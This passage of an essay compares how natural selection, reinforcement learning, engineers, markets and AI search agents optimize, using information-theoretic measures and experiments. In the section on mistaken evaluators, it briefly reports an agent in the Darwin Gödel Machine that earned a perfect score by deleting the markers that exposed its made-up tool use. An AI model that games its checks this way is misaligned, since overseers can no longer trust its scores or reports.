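The difference is largest when the model is bad at the task. Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for its group of attempts, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, 99% of groups of eight fail completely.

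Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared pretraining with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025). In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and then sees the real one. Each token supplies up to 16 bits of information at first and about 3 once the model has learned most of what is predictable. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on the longest tasks, before it gets a reward worth at most 1 bit. Ord concluded that the information available per unit of computation is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

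Ord stressed that these are upper limits. A model may not absorb everything it is shown, graded rewards can carry more than 1 bit, and much internet text is of little use. Reinforcement learning was also clearly working. Ord tentatively suggested that this was because it is narrow, and a few bits may be enough to learn one kind of task very well but not to improve at everything else.

### Delivered, stored and used

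If rewards carry so little information, a network should need little room to store what it learns from them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a network and trains a small set of added numbers. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA, with three million trainable numbers, performed as well as training the whole network.

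Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, started with a model of about 7 billion parameters that solved 76% of a set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91% while training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes in total.

The model attempted 7,500 problems four times each, in three passes, so it received 90,000 rewards and at most 90,000 bits. It could store no more than 208 bits in the trained parameters. Training used these to select among behaviours that the existing weights already made easy to reach, and accuracy rose by 15 percentage points. The limit on bits received, the limit on bits stored and the gain in accuracy cannot be calculated from one another. Morris and colleagues add that the model may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

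When they trained the same 13 parameters on worked solutions instead, the model reached only 83%. A worked solution contains many more bits than a reward, but most of them concern its wording, and the training data doesn't mark which parts matter. In their experiments, supervised training needed to change 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to do as well as training on rewards.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) turns this into a general objection to counting bits. Reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, which is nearly impossible in pretraining. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers usually works less well, even though every token then provides information. The essay, which describes itself as speculative, suggests that rewards provide few bits but all of them concern success at the task, while most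 pretraining bits concern something else. It still accepts part of the original argument, that rewards are enough when a good policy is only a few bits away from the current one but can't teach a model language from scratch.

Several papers give other reasons why a large signal may not be useful. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who compare two replies without paying attention. Their choices may be split evenly, which gives each label close to the maximum entropy of 1 bit but reveals almost nothing about which reply is better. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) notes that a learner may also be unable to use information it has received. For example, the product of two very large primes determines the primes, but a learner may have no practical way to find them.

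A few bits can also make a large difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of eight finished training runs conveys at most 3 bits about how the runs are graded, the same figure as when one of eight children survives. The best run may still score far higher than the rest.

The figures of 1 bit per generation and 3 bits per token measure different things, so they don't show that pretraining learns three times as much per step. The pretraining figure is how much a model could learn from each token. The figure for natural selection was meant to be how much a species retains per generation, and Hledík and colleagues showed that it can be far too low.

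### Three kinds of adaptation on one scale

One way to avoid this is to give every process the same task and measure how much each still has to learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) does this in a simple model. Each generation, the environment favours one of two actions, A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Organisms that choose the wrong action leave no offspring, so a lineage that always chooses A dies out the first time the environment favours B. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if a fraction *p* of its members choose A. If a fraction *f* choose A instead, the growth it loses per generation is exactly the KL divergence of *f* from *p*. Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret.

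Suppose *p* changes from 40% to 60%, and only one organism in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed, and the better-adapted lineage has to outgrow the other.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the other organisms also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. In the example they close 10% of the gap to the best behaviour each generation.
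- In agent-directed evolution, they first generate *n* variants of their behaviour, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half in the example. An evaluator keeps the best variant, and learning then continues from there.

Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories and recorded the average number of generations needed to remove most of the regret.

| Process | 90% removed | 99% removed |
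|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Most of the Darwinian delay comes from the rarity of the adapted lineage. The rarer that lineage is at the start, the longer the delay, with no upper limit. If it is absent, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation. A Darwinian population stores what it learns only in the shares of the two lineages, whereas in the other two processes each organism also inherits some of what was learned.

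The long-run speeds provably follow the same order as in the table if learning closes more than a fraction 1 − *e*^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the initial regret in nats. This threshold is 7.8% in the example. If learning closed only 5% of the gap per generation, the long-run Lamarckian rate would be 0.10 per generation and the Darwinian rate 0.16. Slow learning can reduce the long-run rate because it improves the badly adapted lineage just enough to keep the other lineage from replacing it quickly.

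Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always recognizes the best one. These assumptions guarantee that agent-directed evolution beats Lamarckian evolution. The ranking is also based on the number of generations, although a generation with ten variants takes more work than one with none.

More variants always make regret decline faster, but how much faster depends on the problem. If one variant can close almost the whole gap, *n* variants add 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), or roughly 2 ln *n*, to the rate of decline. The sum in brackets is also the average outcome score of best-of-*n* sampling in nats. If a variant can close at most half the gap, one variant adds 0.61 to the rate, and no number of variants can add more than 1.39.

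When the evaluator has the wrong target, the organisms approach it exactly as fast as they would have approached the right one, and extra variants get them there sooner. If the best behaviour is 60% but the evaluator's target is 90%, true regret falls until the organisms reach 60%, then rises to almost four times its initial value. Quality also rose and then fell in Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiments. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that revealed when it had made up its use of a tool.

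Natural selection can eventually correct the error, because reproduction depends on the real environment and not on the evaluator. The correction takes longest when the error is small. The rare lineage that was right from the start makes up half the population after about 40 generations when the target is 90%, but takes about 1,800 generations when the target is 55%, because its advantage is then very slight.

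## How a weak process can build a stronger agent

Even if natural selection gains only a few bits of information per generation, the brains it built may still be able to do a lot of optimizing. A machine can't give out more energy than it takes in, but that doesn't imply a similar limit on optimization.

Suppose each twenty-switch lock from the earlier example now has a screen that displays its code. Selection tries random programs until one of them reads the screen and sets the switches to match. If only one random program in 2⁵⁰ does this, finding it takes 50 bits of selection. The program then opens 1,000 locks with independent codes. Setting the switches at random would open all 1,000 locks with a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the program achieves 20,000 outcome bits.

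The extra bits come from the screens. The program contains none of the codes when selection finishes, and it reads 20 bits from each lock's screen as it works. A program that opened the same locks without reading the screens would have to contain all 1,000 codes. Selection would need about 20,000 bits to find the right codes, and they would not help with the next lock. Training does not always favour the program that reads the screens, but when it does, selection needs only 50 bits however many locks there are.

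The intuition is still partly right, because the two figures use different defaults. The default is a random program for the 50 bits and random switch settings for the 20,000 bits. If the default for the locks were also a random program, all 1,000 would open with a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, because almost the only random programs that could open them are those that read the screens. Opening the locks would then score about 50 bits, the same as the selection process that produced the program.

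The data processing inequality is the general rule that passing two probability distributions through the same steps cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Selection that moves the distribution of programs by 50 bits therefore can't move the distribution of lock states, or of anything the locks affect, more than 50 bits from what random programs would produce. So the intuition is correct when we compare the agent with another agent drawn at random. It fails when we compare the agent with no agent, or with one that acts at random, and this is usually the comparison people have in mind when they call an agent powerful.

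### What a controller gains by observing

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much observation can help. Their measure is entropy, which counts uncertainty in bits. A system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has 3 bits of entropy, and a system whose state is certain has none. The theorem is:

entropy removed ≤ the most a blind controller could remove + information observed

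A blind controller acts without information about the current state. The information a controller observes is the mutual information between its action and that state, which is the number of bits that knowing one would reveal about the other. Touchette and Lloyd called feedback control "essentially a zero sum game", since each observed bit lets a controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than a blind controller could.

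Their simplest example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller that can leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty, since flipping an unknown bit leaves it unknown. A controller that observes the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the result is always 0. It gains 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 11% of the time, it gains half a bit of information and removes half a bit of entropy.

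A later proof, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, groups cases by the action the controller takes. Within each group, the controller acts like a blind controller that always takes that action, but starts from a narrower range of states. It can't remove more of the remaining entropy than a blind controller could. Any further reduction in entropy comes from this narrowing, whose average size equals the information the controller observed.

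For a lock, the state is which of its twenty switches are in the wrong position. If each switch is equally likely to be right or wrong, the state has 20 bits of entropy, and flipping switches blindly removes none of it. A program that reliably gets every switch right must therefore observe at least 20 bits per lock, or 20,000 bits for 1,000 locks, which is exactly how much the screens supply.

The bound can be far below the true figure. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, describes a game in which a computer picks a random string of five binary digits and a player enters a guess. The computer outputs 00000 if the guess is right and the original string otherwise. A player who sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last is right half the time, which lowers the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. A player who sees none of the digits could lower it by at most 1 bit,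 whatever the starting distribution. The theorem therefore shows that the first player observed at least 1.17 bits, but that player actually observed 4.

In a harsher version of the game, a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. Suppose the computer starts by choosing between two strings with equal probability, so the initial entropy is 1 bit. A player who learns which string it chose can always match it, which reduces the entropy to zero. A blind player guesses wrong half the time, which raises the entropy to about 3.5 bits. Observing one bit therefore makes a difference of about 3.5 bits in the final entropy. This is consistent with the theorem only because the theorem's baseline is the best blind result from *any* starting distribution. If the computer always picked the same string, a blind player could match it every time and keep the entropy at zero.

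Like KL divergence, entropy doesn't measure whether the result is good. A program that always put every switch in the wrong position would remove 20 bits per lock without opening any of them. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to other convex cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021). But simply replacing entropy with expected utility makes the bound useless. The blind controller could start with a lock whose code matched its fixed guess, and would open it every time. The baseline would then already equal the best possible result, so observation could not improve on it.

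### A password worth a million bits

Wentworth asked whether observing one more bit lets a system perform at most one more bit of optimization. To count bits of optimization, Wentworth imagined giving the system a random goal, letting it act, and having an observer try to infer the goal from the outcome alone. If the system can choose any of eight outcomes, the observer can learn which of eight goals it was given, which counts as 3 bits.

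Observing a few bits can let a sender convey far more than that many extra bits. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but outputs all zeros unless the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets through once in 2⁵⁰ attempts and conveys about a billionth of a bit on average. Observing the password lets the sender convey the full million bits, which multiplies the capacity by about 2⁵⁰, or roughly 10¹⁵.

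Even one bit of information about a channel can add hundreds of bits to its capacity. Suppose the message is a 1,000-bit number, and a coin toss decides whether only odd or only even numbers get through. A sender who knows the result can convey 999 bits every time. If the sender doesn't know it, half the messages fail, and the capacity drops to about 500 bits.

The password example is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's result. Suppose the million bits at the receiving end start out random, and the right password lets a controller overwrite them all with zeros. The best starting condition for a blind controller is one where the password is the one it enters, so that it removes a million bits of entropy without observing anything. Touchette and Lloyd's baseline therefore already includes the million bits, and observation can add at most 50 more. Wentworth's baseline is a sender who faces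 a random password and almost never enters the right one. Touchette and Lloyd also measure a different quantity from Wentworth. Theirs is how far uncertainty falls, whatever the controller's goal, while his depends on how many different goals a system could achieve.

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) examines what must already be in place for a password to unlock so much optimization. It models the world as a long row of bits with fixed rules for changing them. The rules are reversible, like the microscopic laws of physics. A lock is made of rules such as "if these two bits match, swap those two", each of which takes four addresses to write down. In a row of about four million bits, each address takes 22 bits, so each rule takes 88. A lock that guards a million bits needs a million such rules, or 88 million bits.

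Learning these rules one at a time would take far more bits of knowledge than the bits of optimization gained. But the rules are repetitive, and a loop that performs the same swap along two stretches of the row takes only about 108 bits to describe. dr s concluded that one observed bit can enable any amount of optimization if the world is already set up to allow it.

People set up bank accounts and safes this way on purpose, but natural regularities can have the same effect. In the discussion of Wentworth's question, someone cited the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer and explosives. It takes very few bits to specify the catalyst, and the same catalyst works in every factory. The 13 numbers that made a language model better at school mathematics may be another case, since the model largely had those abilities already.

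### Conservation of information

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher prominent in the intelligent design movement, and the engineer Robert Marks argue that search can never gain information for free. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) uses the example of a target in one of the 16 squares of a grid. A random guess succeeds once in 16 tries, so the problem's difficulty is 4 bits. The paper defines the active information of a better search as the base-2 logarithm of how many times likelier it is to succeed than a random guess. Searching only the right-hand column is worth 2 bits if the target is there, since the chance of success rises to one in four, but the search always fails if the target is elsewhere.

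A searcher's probabilities of choosing each of the 16 squares must add up to 1. Any search's chance of success, averaged over all the places the target might be, is therefore 1 in 16, the same as for a random guess. The better-known no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, extends this to searches that learn from the scores of the candidates they test. All such searches do equally well on average over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, as long as they never test the same candidate twice.

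Dembski and Marks then prove that finding a good search can be harder than finding the target. Suppose the target is one of 16 squares, and we want a search that chooses it half the time. Such a search is eight times as likely to succeed as a random guess, so it has 3 bits of active information. But if we draw a search at random from all the ways to distribute probability over the squares, the chance that it is at least this good is only one in 32,768. Finding such a search therefore takes 15 bits, compared with 4 for finding the target directly.

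In *The Conservation of Information*, Dembski (2006) argued that finding a successful search always takes at least as much information as completing the original search. ID The Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), a podcast episode with Dembski, applies this principle to theories of how life arose. On this view, a search only redistributes existing information, so natural selection could not have produced brains unless something else supplied the information.

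The code-reading program shows how much the result depends on the choice of average. By Dembski and Marks's formula, finding a search that opens one particular twenty-switch lock half the time would take about a million bits. Finding the program takes 50 bits, and it opens every lock. Dembski and Marks draw the probabilities of the million codes with no rule connecting them, so nearly every search they draw is close to blind guessing. A random program, however, can contain a rule that covers all the codes, such as "enter whatever is on the screen".

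The no-free-lunch theorem relies on a similar average. Most ways of assigning scores to designs are pure noise, so no selection process could make progress by using the scores of some designs to predict the scores of similar ones. But if turning a plant's leaves slightly towards the light helps it grow, turning them a little further often helps again. Natural selection can exploit this pattern without containing any information about it in advance.

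Dembski and Marks accept that smooth landscapes help a search, but they count the smoothness as information and ask where it came from. For natural selection, it came from physics and chemistry, which selection did not have to search for. One can still ask why the laws of nature produce smooth landscapes, but measuring the answer in bits would require a probability for every possible set of laws. Dembski and Marks treat all possibilities as equally likely when we know nothing about them, and that default needs as much defence as any other. Their way of counting information is a useful reminder that a good search depends on something outside itself, but it does not measure how hard such a search is to obtain for a selection process in a structured world.

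A recent theorem about agents gives some idea of how much structure can save. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, where the agent always knows the current state. It assumes all possible environments are equally likely, so the effect of an action in one state reveals nothing about its effect in another. The policy that earns the most reward then contains exactly *n* × log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. With three states and two actions, there are eight possible policies. Each is the best in an eighth of the environments, so learning which is best gives 3 bits.

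If we treat each display on a lock as a state and each code as an action, the formula gives about 21 million bits. A program would need to contain roughly that many bits if every display stood for an unrelated code. Fifty bits are enough for the code reader because all the locks follow the same rule.

No fixed exchange rate links the bits that selection spends on an agent to the bits the agent achieves, even for a single program:

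| What selection built | Bits spent | Where it works | Outcome bits achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reader | 50 | One lock | 20 |
| Code reader | 50 | 1,000 locks | 20,000 |
| Code reader | 50 | 1,000 locks with broken screens | About 0 |
| List of codes | 20,000 | The 1,000 locks on the list | 20,000 |
| List of codes | 20,000 | 1,000 other locks | About 0 |

Low estimates of how fast natural selection gains information therefore don't imply a limit on what brains can do. Even if natural selection added only Worden's 12.5 kilobytes of design information to the human brain in two million years, a person can take in more than that by reading one novel.

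## Selection and agents compared on the same task

We can give a selection process and an agent the same task and score their results the same way, even without a fixed rate for converting between their bits. The comparison also has to count the time, materials and number of tests each one used. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if nobody counts these, the most powerful method is usually an exhaustive search.

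### Power divided by resources

Yudkowsky's remedy is to divide optimization power by the resources used, but the resulting efficiency depends on which resource we count. Suppose, using invented figures, that a search program and an engineer design equally good wings, each worth 20 bits.

| Resource | Program | Engineer | More bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 hour | 160 hours | Program |
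| Designs tested | 1 million | 20 | Engineer |
| Energy | 500 kWh | 16 kWh | Engineer |
| Computation | 10²⁰ operations | 6 × 10²⁰ operations | Program |

The engineer's energy figure assumes a body that runs on 100 watts, and the computation figure assumes a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Estimates of the brain's speed vary enormously, and at 10¹³ operations per second the engineer would beat selection on computation as well.

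Dividing the score by the resources used also penalizes a process for running longer. The best of 1,024 random designs scores 10.8 bits on average, or about 0.01 bits per design. The best of 1,048,576 scores 20.8 bits, or about 0.00002 bits per design. The method is the same, but its measured efficiency is lower by a factor of about 500. Natural selection has tested an immense number of organisms, so some of its apparent inefficiency may come from this effect.

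In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that dividing optimization power by resources is naive. The economist Robin Hanson had objected to it and proposed a production function, which gives the output for every combination of inputs and so shows how much another hour or another test would add. Yudkowsky replied that this works best when we already know what a system is trying to produce and how its work breaks down into tasks. Market prices could convert all the inputs into money, but then we couldn't measure the intelligence of the economy that set those prices.

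Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one optimizer ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. This would leave some pairs unranked, such as the program and the engineer in the table. He was still confident that human engineers would rank above natural selection, arguing that with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments they would make products far superior to anything in biology. This is plausible, but nobody can test it. The number of experiments also explains little by itself, since without cumulative selection the best of 10⁴⁴ random designs would score only about 147 bits.

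### How much computation natural selection used

Computation looks like a promising common resource because brains and computers both perform it. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to rerun the evolution of nervous systems. They assumed about 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, then multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. The simplest models of a neuron need about 1,000 operations per second, and a much more detailed one needs about a million. Over a billion years, the total is between 3 × 10⁴⁴ and 4 × 10⁴⁷ operations.

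Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on forecasting advanced AI used a lower figure. She assumed that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment together performed about 10²⁵ operations per second, and that this continued for about 10¹⁶ seconds, for a total of 10⁴¹ operations. For a human lifetime, she multiplied 10¹⁵ operations per second by 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10²⁴. By these estimates, natural selection used 10¹⁷ times as much computation as one person uses to grow up and learn a profession.

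That ratio doesn't measure how much better people are at optimizing, because the two totals count computation used for different things. A lifetime of learning starts with a brain that natural selection already produced. The larger total also counts every operation in every insect's brain as part of the computation used by selection, although those operations were steering the insect towards food and away from predators. Selection depended only on how many offspring the insect left. A programmer might get a similar outcome from a test that takes much less computation.

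Other assumptions make the estimates too low. They leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies, weather and everything else that determined which animals survived. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a selection effect. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that almost never happens, so we can't infer from our own history how many planets' worth of computation natural selection would typically need to produce intelligence.

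### Birds and aircraft

Natural selection and engineers have both produced things that fly, which can be compared by the energy they need to carry a kilogram one metre. In 2007 researchers tracked a bar-tailed godwit that flew about 11,700 km from Alaska to New Zealand without stopping. If the bird weighed 600 grams at the start and burned 300 grams of fat, which contains about 39 kilojoules per gram, it would have used roughly 1 joule per metre. Dividing by its average weight of 450 grams gives about 2.2 joules per kilogram per metre.

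A Boeing 747-400 burns about 12 litres of fuel per kilometre. At an average weight of 320 tonnes, it uses about 1.3 joules per kilogram per metre, so by total weight the engineers' design seems slightly more efficient than the godwit. But most of that weight is aircraft and fuel. If we count only 400 passengers, at 100 kg each with luggage, the 747 uses about 10 joules per kilogram per metre. The godwit uses only 3.3 if we count just the 300 grams that reached New Zealand.

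Size and speed also affect the result. Large flyers generally need less energy per kilogram than small ones, which favours the jet. A budgerigar, at about 35 grams, needs around five times as much per kilogram as the godwit. The jet also flies about fifteen times as fast as the godwit, and a slower aircraft could save some of the energy the jet uses to overcome drag.

A comparison at similar sizes favours natural selection much more clearly. In 2011 the company AeroVironment demonstrated a 19-gram robot hummingbird that could fly for about eleven minutes on its battery. Ruby-throated hummingbirds weigh at most a third as much, and cross about 800 km of the Gulf of Mexico on stored fat. Much of the difference comes from fat, which holds many times as much energy per gram as a battery.

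Energy used per kilogram per metre is not a useful measure for flyers that draw power from the air. A wandering albatross can travel using less than 1 joule per kilogram per metre because it gains energy from differences in wind speed. A pilot has flown a glider more than 3,000 km in a day without fuel.

All these figures measure the flyers, not the processes that designed them. Engineers took 66 years to get from the first powered aeroplane to the first 747, while birds have been evolving for over 100 million years. But birds also had to find food, repair their own bodies and raise young, which no aircraft can do, so they didn't evolve just to carry the most weight for the least energy. As agents, the engineers could calculate and keep written records, but their designs also went through selection, because they tested wings in wind tunnels and airlines stopped buying the worse aircraft.

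### The wheel experiment

Human technology improves partly because people understand it and partly because they copy whatever works. An experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2019 tried to separate these two causes. French students, in 14 chains of five, adjusted four weights on the spokes of a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel roll faster and could see the previous student's last two designs and their speeds.

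The average speed on a student's final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5, so the designs seemed to have improved without any gain in understanding.

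In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory, and the wheels improved at about the same rate. Students who inherited a theory about only one of the two relevant physical properties understood that property better and the other one worse. They also tried a narrower range of designs. The theory therefore helped them search some designs but kept them from noticing others.

*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by one of the critics, identifies a problem with the test. Students could answer "no difference" for each pair, which was always wrong. If they expected all three answers to be right equally often, they would lose about a third of their marks. The critics built their own wheel, removed the "no difference" option and wrote longer tests. In their replication, understanding rose along with speed. Understanding also rose in a later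 experiment with degraded information, which Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues describe in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to wheel speed, but the participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were correlated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels, when they had practised building them. This weakens the evidence that understanding stayed the same, but the correlation doesn't establish whether the theories made the wheels faster or people learned better theories from faster wheels.

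The two sides may also mean different things by "understanding". In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes argues that the critics have not clearly separated technical reasoning from other kinds of reasoning, and that their opponents define copying only by its results, leaving open what happens in the copier's mind.

A follow-up experiment made understanding useless, which avoided the problem of measuring it. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex assigned 450 people to three versions of the task, with 30 chains of five people for each. One group adjusted a digital wheel and watched it roll. Another adjusted four sliders that earned the same payoffs as the wheel's weights, but was not told about a wheel. For the third group, the experimenters randomly shuffled the payoffs among the slider settings,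 so the result of one setting gave no information about similar settings.

Payoffs rose in all three groups, by between 1.2 and 1.6 pence per generation, so keeping good designs was enough to produce some improvement. But people whose sliders followed the wheel's payoffs earned about 11 pence more than people whose payoffs were random. At the random group's rate of improvement, a gain that large would take more than eight generations. Some of this advantage was luck, because people like to start with balanced settings, which on this wheel happened to pay 22.6 pence on average, compared with 8.4 for unbalanced ones.

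Saral and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 450 more people. This time the weights were unequal, and the goal was to make the wheel roll as slowly as possible without stopping. Balanced settings no longer gave anyone a head start. The advantage of a predictable structure fell to 3.9 pence, or about four generations' worth, and came mainly from the first three generations. Seeing an actual wheel made no measurable difference in either experiment.

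These results suggest that reasoning speeds up the search but is not necessary for it. They don't show what a process without any agents would achieve, because even when the payoffs were random, people compared numbers and could return to a good setting before passing it on. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin objected that the students in the original experiment were not choosing designs at random, noting that they had avoided settings that reduced both acceleration and speed.

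The number of people also matters when we count resources. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple learning programs produce virtual artefacts. They found that human reasoning was important to innovation, but that groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time. Groups have a clear advantage when we compare by elapsed time, but they also use many more person-hours.

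### Traders who bid at random

In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much of a market's success depends on intelligent traders. They set up a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer knew what a unit was worth to them, and each seller knew what it cost. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total profit divided by the largest total possible.

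Business students traded in some of the markets, and computer programs that chose prices at random traded in others. Gode and Sunder called the programs zero-intelligence traders. Some programs could bid any amount, while others could not make trades that would lose them money.

| Traders | Average efficiency across five markets |
|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 78% |
| Random, no losses allowed | 99% |
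| Human | 98% |

Random prices do little harm because a price only divides the gains from a trade. If a seller's cost is 80 and a buyer values the unit at 120, they gain 40 in total at any price. Efficiency falls when the wrong people trade, for instance when a buyer who values a unit at 90 buys it from a seller whose cost is 100. The ban on losses rules this out. It also lets buyers with high valuations bid over a wider range, so they tend to outbid the others.

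In 1997 the computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that Gode and Sunder's result was less general than it seemed. Economic theory predicts that goods will trade at the price where supply equals demand. Random traders get close to this price on average when the supply and demand curves are nearly mirror images, as they were in Gode and Sunder's markets. With other curves, the average price can be far from the prediction.

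Suppose six sellers each have one unit that costs them 50, and twelve buyers each value a unit at 150. Competition between buyers should push the price up to 150. Random traders who avoid losses will trade at prices throughout the range from 50 to 150, so their average price will be below that. Yet once all six units have sold, the market scores 100% on efficiency regardless of the prices, because every possible trade creates a gain of 100.

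Cliff and Bruten then gave their traders a simple learning rule, which raised or lowered each trader's profit margin in response to recent bids and trades. These traders didn't forecast or plan, but they brought prices close to the theoretical value in markets where the random traders had failed.

Gode and Sunder's experiment involved no selection among traders, although it is sometimes taken as evidence for the power of market competition. No trader went bankrupt or copied a more successful rival, so the experiment doesn't test theories in which wealth moves to better traders over time. The efficiency came from the auction's rules and the ban on losses, both of which people had designed. A trader's apparent intelligence may belong to the institution, which may in turn contain the work of other agents.

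### Searching for better programs

Recent experiments compare fixed search procedures with AI agents more directly by having both improve computer programs. A fixed procedure picks an earlier program by a set rule, has a language model modify it, tests the new version and repeats. An agent reads the results so far and decides what to change, what to test and when to stop.

*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches over up to 100 rounds. One task was to make a program run in as few steps, or cycles, as possible on a simulated processor. All methods in the table used the same language model, GPT-5.4. Each cost is the method's average cost per round multiplied by the number of rounds it took to reach its best result.

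| Method | What directs the search | Best result (cycles) | Round | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgents | Procedure | 3,015 | 98 | $101 |
| OpenEvolve | Procedure | 2,464 | 100 | $57 |
| Codex | Agent | 1,667 | 4 | $4 |
| AEvo | Agent, supervised by another agent | 1,138 | 99 | $122 |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, beat both procedures at a small fraction of their cost, but it found nothing better after the fourth round. Zhang and colleagues observed that coding agents often stop early when further improvement becomes difficult, even if their instructions encourage a long search. A fixed procedure keeps going however unpromising its latest attempts look.

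Agents did not win every task. With the same model, HyperAgents scored 0.924 and Codex 0.918 on a problem about constructing a mathematical function, where higher scores were better. The two tied on a task to fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. Codex reached the shared best score in three rounds, while HyperAgents took 47, each costing about four times as much.

AEvo combines the two approaches. A supervising agent reads the history of the search and edits the instructions, tools or procedure for the next stage. A fixed outer structure keeps records, protects the scoring program and continues the search after an agent would have stopped. Increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 200 lowered AEvo's best result slightly, from 1,138 cycles to 1,121. Codex achieves most of the improvement for $4, while AEvo produces the best final program for about thirty times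 as much, so which is better depends on the budget.

Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026) found an advantage for more structured selection in *RoboPhD*. They gave three methods 1,500 evaluations each on four tasks, with each evaluation testing one candidate on one example. Their own method, RoboPhD, holds tournaments between three candidates and updates their ratings as in chess. GEPA keeps any candidate that is best on at least one test example. In Autoresearch, a single agent works in one continuous session and keeps a change only if it improves the score.

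| Task | Starting program | RoboPhD | GEPA | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | 27.8% | 65.8% | 58.5% | 54.2% |
| Database queries | 52.2% | 64.5% | 60.4% | 60.7% |
| Financial questions | 17.7% | 50.4% | 40.0% | 48.2% |
| Cloud scheduling (cost) | 96.5 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 87.6 |

RoboPhD won the first three tasks, and the single agent won the last, where its program had fewer than 90 lines. Borthwick and colleagues suggest that small adjustments helped more than a variety of designs on this simpler task.

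The tournaments worked even though each one ranked candidates unreliably. Suppose three candidates would solve 70%, 69% and 68% of all possible problems. In a round of 20 problems, the best of them comes first only 45% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Ratings combine the results of many rounds, so a small advantage for better candidates can add up. Natural selection also works despite unreliable individual outcomes, such as a deer with a useful mutation dying young.

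But the tournament was not the only reason for RoboPhD's success, and possibly not the main one. A version with only two candidates per round, in which the winner stays on, did slightly better on the puzzles and only 2.5 percentage points worse on the financial questions. Before a candidate competes, the agent that wrote it also tests it on earlier problems and revises it. Removing this step caused a larger loss, lowering the score on the financial questions from 50.4% to 41.2%.

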